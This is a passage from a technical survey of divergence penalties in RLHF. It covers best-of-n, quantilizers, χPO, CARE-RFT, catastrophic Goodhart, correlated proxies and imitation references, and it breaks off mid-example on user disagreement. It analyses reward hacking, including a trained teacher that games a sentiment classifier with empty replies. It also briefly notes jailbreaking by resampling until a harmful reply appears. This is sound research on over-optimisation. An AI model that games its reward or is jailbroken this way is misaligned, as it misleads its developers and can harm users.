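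Best-of-n needs about 693,000 draws to produce a one-in-a-million proof half the time, whereas a trained policy could do it within 6.2 nats. On ordinary tasks, best-of-n is at much less of a disadvantage. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which it matched or beat reinforcement learning on win rate for a given KL divergence. They study a softer variant that picks among the $n$ draws at random, favouring high scores. This variant can also return only an answer it has drawn, so it can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of $n$.

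Outsiders can also use best-of-n for jailbreaking, as Aminian and colleagues mention, by sampling many replies and keeping one that complies. All the caps here apply to a single answer, so repeated sampling raises the chance of getting a harmful one. If a ratio cap holds the probability of a harmful answer to 2.7 in a million, the probability of getting at least one in 10,000 attempts is still 2.7%.

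### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a safety measure that imposes a ratio cap. A quantilizer ranks actions by a proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the reference's probability, and samples from the actions it keeps in their original proportions. Each of these actions becomes $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference.

*when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains Taylor's proof that this is the best policy under a ratio cap of $t=1/q$. The policy gives the action with the highest proxy score as much probability as the cap permits, then does the same for the next highest, until the probabilities sum to one, though the last action may get less than its cap. Compared with this policy, any other permitted policy moves probability from a higher-scoring action to a lower-scoring one.

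The safety guarantee covers any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody has thought to measure. If $c(y)$ is the harm from an answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[d\,c]\le t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

A limit on KL divergence does not cap the policy's average harm at a fixed multiple of the reference's, because the policy can concentrate on the most harmful answers. A guarantee that does set such a cap is useful only if the reference's average harm is small, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic answer may already make that average too large.

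For the shop's chatbot, a ratio cap of 2 produces a policy that explains the rules 20% of the time, asks for the order number 78% of the time and promises a refund 2% of the time. Its average reward is 0.82 and its KL divergence is 0.335 nats. The policy with the highest average reward at that KL divergence promises refunds 8% of the time and has an average reward of 0.85. Compared with that policy, the ratio cap lowers the average reward by 0.03 and cuts refund promises by three quarters.

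The cap is less useful when the good answers are rare too. If the reference policy produces a proof once in a million samples, a research team that wants that proof most of the time would need $t$ above 500,000, and a cap that high protects against almost nothing.

### Why a learned reward calls for chi-squared

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make a case for chi-squared that doesn't depend on any particular harmful answer. They consider a developer who has human comparisons between answers from the reference policy and can't collect more. A reward model fitted to those comparisons will be fairly accurate on typical reference answers, but it may be less accurate on the new policy's answers.

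If $\Delta(y)$ is the reward model's error, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\Delta|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[d\,|\Delta|\big]\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove a version for differences in reward, which are all that comparisons reveal. Suppose the root-mean-square error on reference answers is 0.01. All of it could sit on the one-in-a-million answer, as an error of 10. A policy within one nat of KL divergence can give that answer 9.5% of the time, for an average error of 0.95. With a chi-squared divergence of at most 1, the average error can't exceed 0.014. This is the sense in which they call KL regularisation too weak. (Laidlaw and co-authors reach a chi-squared limit from another assumption, that the proxy reward correlates with the true one under the reference policy.)

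Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO rearranges the tilting formula so that $\lambda\log d(y)$ stands in for the reward, then trains the policy to give the preferred answer of each pair a higher value than the rejected one. Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, replaces $\log d$ with $d+\log d$. This corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. (Their own definition of chi-squared includes the factor of one half.)

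With rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimum under this mixed penalty raises an answer's probability by at most a factor of order $1+R/\lambda$. Under KL alone, the factor can be of order $e^{R/\lambda}$. In the earlier example with $R=1$ and $\lambda=0.0724$, the optimum under the ordinary KL penalty chose the one-in-a-million option half the time. Under the mixed penalty, that option's probability is about 12 in a million, and $\lambda$ would have to fall to about two millionths for the probability to reach one half.

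The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. Leaving out constants that depend on the reward range and the size of the model class, the trained policy's average reward falls short by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m}}+\lambda C+\frac{1}{\lambda m},\qquad C=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons. The first two terms are small if the reference covers $\pi^*$ well, and the last is small if $\lambda$ is not too low. For DPO, comparable guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the ideal policy and that the implied rewards are bounded. The omitted constants also grow exponentially with the reward range, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the standard model of how people choose between answers.

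The theorem is of little use for rare good answers. A policy that always gives the one-in-a-million proof has $C=10^6$, so matching it would take at least millions of comparisons. The method protects against rare answers with mistaken rewards by discounting all rare answers.

In the paper's small example of this mechanism, the reference gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2m)$, and a dud otherwise. The safe answer is worth 1/2, and the rare answers are worth 1 and 0, but nobody knows which is which. About 14% of the time, none of the $m$ comparisons includes either rare answer, and the fitted reward may favour the wrong one. If it does, with $m=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.054$, DPO puts half of its probability on the worthless rare answer and loses 0.25 in average reward relative to the safe answer. At the same $\lambda$, χPO puts 0.05% on that answer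 and loses less than 0.001.

Doubling $\lambda$ to 0.109 cuts DPO's loss in this example to about 0.01, so the example alone isn't enough to reject DPO. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every value of $\lambda$.

They also ran a preliminary experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model on the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three seeds.

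| λ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings the two methods are indistinguishable, but a badly chosen coefficient or too many passes does far less damage with χPO. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because at the same $\lambda$ the χPO policy also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. A comparison at equal KL divergence would better show the effect of the choice of measure.

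In a controlled test, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) confirmed that χPO beats DPO when the comparisons come from the reference policy, but found that χPO can fail when they come from another policy. χPO treats an answer that is common under the reference as well measured even if the data hardly contain it, so it can discount the better answer and favor the worse one. The paper's own method, which trains several models and uses the most pessimistic one, worked in both cases. Developers often train on comparisons of answers from other models, so this failure could arise in practice.

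The argument also depends on fixed data. If a learner keeps collecting feedback, fresh comparisons can correct an overrated answer once the policy starts to produce it. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies such learners and proves that, for a general class of divergences, the gap to the optimum can shrink in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. For this problem, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee as strong as the one in their main theorem, and they offer an iterative version of χPO with a weaker guarantee.

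### The opposite complaint

Huang and colleagues find the KL penalty too weak on rare answers, but Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, find it too strong. They train models on reasoning problems and object that the penalty on a token grows without bound as the reference's probability for it goes to zero. They think this blocks the unfamiliar steps that new reasoning would come from.

Their remedy compares the new policy with a mixture of itself and the reference:

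$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The mixture is at least $\alpha\pi$, so the log ratio is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. They use $\alpha=0.8$, which limits it to 0.22 nats per token. Making a one-in-a-million token certain adds 13.8 nats to the ordinary divergence at that position, but only 0.22 to the new divergence. The new divergence is nearly useless as a cap on rare options, because any budget of 0.22 nats or more at a position permits every choice of token there.

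Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, using three reinforcement learning algorithms. They ran each algorithm with no penalty, with ordinary KL at $\lambda=0.04$, and with the new penalty at the same coefficient. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The MATH score counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on that test.

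| Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| Ordinary KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| CARE-RFT | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

The other algorithms and the larger model show the same pattern. With GRPO and 7 billion parameters, the MATH scores were 72.4% without a penalty, 60.2% with ordinary KL and 69.9% with CARE-RFT. The TruthfulQA scores, in the same order, were 41.2%, 57.6% and 55.7%. The tables give no error bars, but ordinary KL lowers the MATH score by around ten points or more in every case.

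To find what caused the damage from unpenalised training, the team trained the smaller model on only its correct answers or only its incorrect ones. Training on incorrect answers alone, without a penalty, lowered its MATH score to 29% and its TruthfulQA score to 31%. They suggest that lowering the probability of every token in a failed solution also makes the model less likely to produce the many sound steps it contains.

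It is less certain that an unbounded penalty explains the lost reasoning. The penalty has no upper limit, but it grows only logarithmically as the reference probability shrinks. If it applied to the whole answer at $\lambda=0.04$, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy would favour correct solutions as long as the reference found them more than once in about 70 billion tries. Averaging the penalty over tokens, as the paper's objective does, makes it weaker still. A more likely explanation is that the penalty slows learning within a limited training run.

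At equal $\lambda$, the new divergence is always a milder penalty than ordinary KL, so some of its benefit may come from mildness alone. The team varied $\alpha$ and found that the MATH score rose from 51.0% at $\alpha=0$ to 60.0% at 0.8, while the TruthfulQA score fell from 48.0% to 46.5%. They kept $\lambda$ at 0.04 throughout, so they did not test whether ordinary KL with a smaller coefficient would have done as well.

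## Rare options whose reward is overestimated

The caps so far limit how often a policy gives a rare answer, regardless of its effect. But an answer's contribution to average reward or harm is its probability times the size of that reward or harm, so a low probability guarantees a small contribution only if the size is also bounded. This matters in practice because learned rewards may have their largest errors on rare answers.

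### How much reward a small budget can buy

Take an option with reference probability $\varepsilon$ and proxy reward $R$, and suppose everything else earns 0. Let the new policy give the option probability $p=\delta/\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which we assume is above $\varepsilon$ and at most 1, and keep the other answers in their original proportions. Then

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon)\le p\log\frac p\varepsilon\le p\log\frac1\varepsilon=\delta.$$

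The first step drops a term that is negative when $p>\varepsilon$, and the second uses $p\le1$. With $\delta$ nats, the policy can therefore reach an average proxy reward of

$$\frac{\delta R}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

(To get the gain, subtract the reference's own average, $\varepsilon R$, which is negligible for a very rare option.)

With a KL budget of 0.01 nats and an answer that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, $p$ is 0.072%, about half of the exact cap. If the answer has a reward of 1, the average reward rises by less than 0.001. If the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000, the average reward rises by 7.2.

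For an answer with reward $R$ and reference probability $\varepsilon$, the ratio $R/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is roughly the reward a policy can gain per nat of KL. Suppose the reference gives one answer with probability $10^{-1}$, another with $10^{-2}$, and so on. If the answer with probability $10^{-k}$ has reward $k$, the ratio is the same for every answer. If it has reward $k^2$, the ratio grows with $k$, so a policy can achieve any average proxy reward on any positive budget by shifting some probability to a rare enough answer.

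The boundary case is an exponential tail, where the reference's chance of a reward above $x$ shrinks like $e^{-ax}$ and the ratio levels off at $1/a$. If that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the ratio has no limit. The table gives the largest possible gain in average reward for three reward distributions under the reference, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Budget τ | Normal | Exponential | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
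|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | no limit |
| 10 | 4.47 | 12.6 | no limit |

The same is true of harm. If the harm an answer can do is bounded, the caps on probability also cap the average harm. If harm grows faster than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as answers get rarer, no positive KL budget limits the average harm.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They call a reward distribution heavy-tailed if, for every $a>0$, the probability of a reward above $t$ is eventually far larger than $e^{-at}$. They raise that probability to $c/t$ for a fixed $c$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/\Pr(U>t))$, where $U$ is the proxy reward under the reference. With a heavy tail, the logarithm is less than $at$ for large $t$, so the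 divergence is less than $ca$. Since $a$ can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows.

They illustrate this with the t-distribution from the table (unscaled), raising the probability of rewards above $t$ to $t^{-0.8}$ so that the average keeps growing. Working out some values gives:

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward |
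|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.40% | 0.056 | 6 |
| 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 0.0005 | 24 |
| 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000006% | 0.000003 | 95 |

The argument also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so we can treat all texts above the threshold as one option.

The proxy reward is the true utility plus an error. If utility has light tails, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference has almost the same average utility. So if the error has heavy tails, some policies get enormous proxy reward with a tiny divergence and no improvement in utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieved nothing, leaving a policy about as good as the reference. Worse outcomes are possible if utility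 is heavy-tailed too. Replying to a question about this case in the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online version of the work, the author says that KL divergence then barely restricts utility or error, and that even an infinitely negative value is possible.

A model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards are bounded. The theorem matters in practice only if rewards keep growing as answers become rarer, throughout the range of probabilities that training can reach.

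The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. In the same discussion, a reader objects that training would have to sample the extreme answers to learn them, and that rewards so large would stand out. In response, the author changed "impossible" to "difficult" in a claim about how hard such behaviour could be to detect, but still worries about future training methods that optimise better or in ways people can't observe. The objection seems strong for current methods. In the second row of the table, the reference produces a qualifying answer about once in $10^{18}$ tries, so ordinary sampling would never find one.

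Under a plain KL penalty, a heavy-tailed reward leaves the objective with no maximum. Kwa and colleagues expect that training would more likely increase both reward and divergence than shrink the divergence to zero. They are more pessimistic about a cap on divergence. In their toy model, a policy can improve its ordinary answers, exploit errors more often, or exploit more extreme errors. Once the exploited rewards are huge, the policy can raise the proxy reward more if it reaches a more extreme error by giving up some quality in its ordinary answers than by exploiting errors less often. They therefore think true utility would probably end up near the reference policy's.

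A bounded reward prevents the problem, but clipping rewards can cause other errors when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A cap on the density ratio also prevents the problem, because it limits the average size of the error just as it limits average harm.

### What reward models' tails look like

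Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was unclear, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that produces random tokens.

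A sample of 16,000 is unlikely to include any one-in-a-billion answers, so they also ran an optimiser designed to find adversarial text. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so the gain over the average was only 0.0014 per nat. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. If rewards are roughly normal, a policy that favoured high-scoring answers in general could raise the average by up to about five standard deviations with the same divergence.

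This is decent evidence that those two models didn't reward extreme rare texts enough to make them worth the divergence. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because the search covered a minute fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also point out that many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, so an agent rewarded for profits or other real-world outcomes could face a very different reward distribution from one rewarded by a neural network's score.

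### What light tails guarantee

For light enough tails, Mroueh gives a simple ceiling. Suppose the reward $r$ is sub-Gaussian under the reference, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{t(r-\bar r)}\right]\le\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every }t,$$

where $\bar r$ is the reference's average reward. Put $f=t(r-\bar r)$ into the Donsker-Varadhan formula and let $\Delta$ be the change in average reward. Then the KL divergence is at least $t\Delta-t^2\sigma^2/2$. The best choice, $t=\Delta/\sigma^2$, gives

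$$|\Delta|\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

No training algorithm can exceed this bound, since it holds for every policy. It is fairly tight for best-of-n sampling. With normal rewards, the best of 100 answers averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound allows 2.69. If the tails are somewhat heavier (Mroueh's sub-gamma condition), the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

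The bound also limits losses. If *true* utility is sub-Gaussian under the reference, a KL budget of one nat lets its average fall by at most $1.41\sigma$, however faulty the proxy is. But a developer can't verify that assumption from ordinary samples, because it depends on how harmful the reference's rarest answers are.

The square-root relationship first appeared in experiments. Mroueh recounts that Gao and co-authors found in 2022 that the proxy reward of their trained policies rose roughly with the square root of KL divergence. They also scored the policies with a separate "golden" reward, a stand-in for human judgement, which fell as the policies moved further from the reference.

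That deterioration is hard to square with another result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If error and utility both have light tails and are independent, and utility has no upper limit, the theorem says that weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit. Since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence is what fails. The features that fool a reward model may also make an answer worse. (They also allow that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

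Weakening independence even slightly can break the guarantee. In one of their examples, utility is normal with variance 1. The proxy has no error on answers with utility above 1 or below −1, and normal error with variance 4 on those in between. The error averages zero at every level of utility, so the proxy is unbiased. Yet the very highest scores almost all come from middling answers with large errors, and selecting for them can't raise average utility much above 1. (The paper gives the limiting utility as 0, but within the middling group high scores favour the better answers, so the limit should be 1. The point survives.)

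They also prove a version for selection by threshold, which keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds some level. With independent error that is heavy-tailed enough, average utility returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises, so changing the method of optimisation doesn't remove the problem. With very light-tailed independent error, average utility grows without limit.

Mroueh models the deterioration with an upper bound on the true reward gained by optimising the proxy. The bound is the proxy's gain minus a term for how much the proxy overrates the answers that an optimal policy for the true reward would choose. The bound is consistent with the 2022 curves, but the subtracted term depends on the true reward, so nobody can compute it in advance.

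### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a much weaker assumption than independence, requiring only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $\kappa$ under the reference policy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

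Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the gains in average reward over the reference, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. For a model that writes a single reply, their theorem states that

$$G_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1\kappa\left(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, then subtract $\kappa$ times the true reward from the proxy. The difference has mean 0 and variance $1-\kappa^2$ under the reference. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds its average under the new policy by the square root in the formula. This average equals $G_{\text{proxy}}-\kappa G_{\text{true}}$, so rearranging finishes the proof.

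Suppose the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy has gained 0.8 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.9, true reward has risen by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, true reward may have fallen by up to 0.13. A developer who maximises the theorem's lower bound will never end up with less true reward than under the reference policy, because the bound is zero at the reference policy. But improvement isn't guaranteed, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases, for every correlation between 0 and 1, in which a better policy exists and the bound can't rise above zero.

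The correlation must include rare answers, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the true reward has variance 1 and the proxy matches it exactly, except for an error of 1,000 on a one-in-a-million answer. That error has a variance of about 1, so the correlation is about 0.71. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing that answer, in which case the measured correlation would be perfect. The formula would then set the penalty to zero, and an unrestricted policy would give the overrated answer every time.

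Even with a reliable estimate, the guarantee supports making an answer more common only if the answer is already fairly common or scores extraordinarily well. Raising an option's probability while keeping the others in proportion improves the bound only if the option's proxy reward is more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa^2}{\varepsilon}}$$

standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about 4 standard deviations for an answer the reference gives 1% of the time and 436 for a one-in-a-million answer. A strict proof checker could meet the second requirement, because its reward hardly varies under a reference that almost never succeeds. But a correlation of 0.9 would require it to accept fewer than one wrong proof in a million samples. For an ordinary learned reward, the method is therefore most useful when the reference is already capable.

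Laidlaw and colleagues state the theorem for agents that act over many steps, and compare *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations the policies encounter and actions they take over time. In their simulation of an insulin controller, doses slightly lower than the reference's at each step eventually take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences between individual action distributions can miss this because each dose is close to the reference's. The two approaches are equivalent for single replies from a chatbot.

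The table shows median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the language-model column, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
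| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |

For glucose control, nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing occupancy measures, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly matters. For the language model, chi-squared is ahead of KL by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The theory favours chi-squared more clearly than these results do. The approach is still being developed, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy.

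### When the reference policy is an imitation

All of these limits depend on the reference policy's probabilities. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy trained to imitate people who would never give harmful answers still gives those answers more probability than the people would. Harmful answers may therefore be less rare under the reference than a developer hopes.

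Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator to predict a person's behaviour minimises KL(person ‖ imitator). If the imitator gives a 1% chance to something the person never does, this adds only about 0.01 nats to that divergence. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

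A good imitator also has reason to give some probability to actions that never appeared in its data, because the data may not settle what the person would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could have generated the data a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the program's length in bits, and then updates those weights on what the person did.

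Suppose we add the instruction "once event $E$ has happened, switch to earning as much reward as possible" to any program in this mixture. Until $E$ first happens, the altered program makes the same predictions as the original, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the original's. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the altered programs hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture. After $E$, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least that much probability, and a new policy can adopt it with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta\log2$ nats.

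For example, a 20-bit instruction would get a share of about one in a million, and switching to it would take at most 13.9 nats. A realistic instruction would surely be longer, with a length that depends on how simply a program can describe the reward, the event and a search for good policies. At 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far above any budget discussed so far for a single answer. The formal bound also includes a term for the complexity of a number that sets the target reward. But the bound covers the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't grow with the length of that lifetime, so the divergence per token could still be tiny.

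More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They then tested a related effect on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and a policy trained from the same model played a teacher, which earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. A fixed penalty coefficient worked badly because either the teacher found a high-reward strategy and the penalty stopped mattering, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. This looks much like the threshold in $\lambda$ for a rare option. Instead of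 fixing the coefficient, they built a network that enforced a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, since empty replies are easy to predict once both sides are sending them. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it shifted only partway toward empty replies. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, although the divergence per token was lower.

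With GPT-3.5-turbo as judge, the untrained teacher won 88.7% of comparisons against the 20-nat teacher and 84.7% against the 10-nat teacher. The team did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, but discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

The experiment clearly shows that these budgets can permit a large and unwelcome change. This is unsurprising, because 20 nats can make a behaviour certain even if the reference shows it only once in 485 million conversations. The claim about imitation also depends on how often teachers in the training conversations kept answering with silence. Ten nats corresponds to one conversation in about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that silent teachers were that common. They may be right, but they didn't count such conversations. They acknowledge that the silent policy was simple for reasons other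 than maximising reward, so the experiment doesn't test that part of the theory. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of machine learning.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model that remains plausible given the data. If three plausible models put a refund promise at 2%, 0.1% and zero, the cautious reference puts it at zero, and no finite KL budget allows it. As long as the plausible models include a correct model of the trusted person, the reference never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the reference is then within the same budget of the person.

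These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. Earlier work by Cohen and co-authors shows that, for an idealised version of this imitator, the chance of asking shrinks over time. Nobody has a practical way to build the imitator for a large language model. An ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

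## Distortion of average user utility inside a KL ball

A KL budget keeps rare answers rare, even good ones. If the reference policy almost never gives the answer that most users would like best, the trained policy must mostly give answers they like less, and the reward model may have learned the rewards for those answers mostly from comparisons with the rare one. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF can then serve the average user very badly, even with unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation.

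### Users who disagree

Fix one prompt and a finite set of answers. Each user has a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every answer $y$. Asked to choose between $x$ and $y$, the user picks $x$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. At $\beta=5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.2, the figure is 73%.

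RLHF fits the same model to the comparisons, but with a single reward for each answer, as if one person had made all the choices. It treats disagreement between users as noise.

Let $U(y)$ be the average utility of an answer over all users, and $U(\pi)$ the average over answers drawn from a policy. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case value of

$$\frac{\max_{\pi\in B_\tau(\pi_{\text{ref}})}U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

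over all populations of users, reference policies and budgets, as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A method with distortion 1 always finds the best policy in the ball. The term comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, where it measures how much average utility a voting rule can lose because it sees only which options people prefer and not how strongly.

The benchmark is the best policy in the KL ball the method was restricted to. Gölz and colleagues considered instead using a ball whose radius is the KL divergence of the method's own output from the reference policy. They rejected this because a method that always returned the reference policy would then look perfect.

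Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on what counts as zero utility, which can't be inferred from comparisons. Adding 0.5 to all of a user's utilities wouldn't change any of the user's choices, but it would bring every ratio closer to 1.

### What the fitted reward measures

Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which developers draw the answers to be compared, and let $p(y\succ z)$ be the share of users' choices between $y$ and $z$ that go to $y$. The Borda score of an answer, named after an 18th-century voting rule, is its average win rate against answers drawn from $\mu$:

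$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\,[\,p(y\succ z)\,].$$

With enough data and a separate reward for each answer, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by this score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in $r(y)$ can't improve the likelihood, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\,[\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\,].$$

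The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so a higher score means a higher reward.

An answer's reward therefore depends on which answers it was compared with. If nearly all comparisons involving $a$ or $b$ are with a third answer $c$, the fit will rank $a$ and $b$ by how often users prefer each to $c$, regardless of which one users prefer when comparing $a$ and $b$ directly.

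### An example where RLHF chooses badly

Gölz and colleagues build their lower bound for RLHF on this weakness. Their example is abstract, so suppose that people ask a chatbot how to sort a list. Answer $a$ points them to the manual, $b$ gives code in Fortran, and $c$ gives code in Python. Most users work in Python, and a small minority work in Fortran. At $\beta=5$, the construction has these utilities:

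| Users | Share | a (manual) | b (Fortran) | c (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python users | 93.7% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fortran users | 6.3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.187 | 0.063 | 0.937 |

For general $\beta$, the minority's share is $\delta=10/(10+e^\beta)$ and the majority values $a$ at $1/\beta$. The Python answer has at least $4e^\beta$ wordings, or 594 at $\beta=5$. Developers draw both answers in each pair uniformly from the full list of 596 answers, so only about one pair in 178,000 compares $a$ with $b$.

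When users do see that pair, $a$ wins 68.5% of the time. But the rewards depend almost entirely on how each does against $c$:

| Users | a beats c | b beats c |
|---|---|---|
| Python users | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Fortran users | 50% | 99.3% |
| All users | 4.8% | 6.9% |

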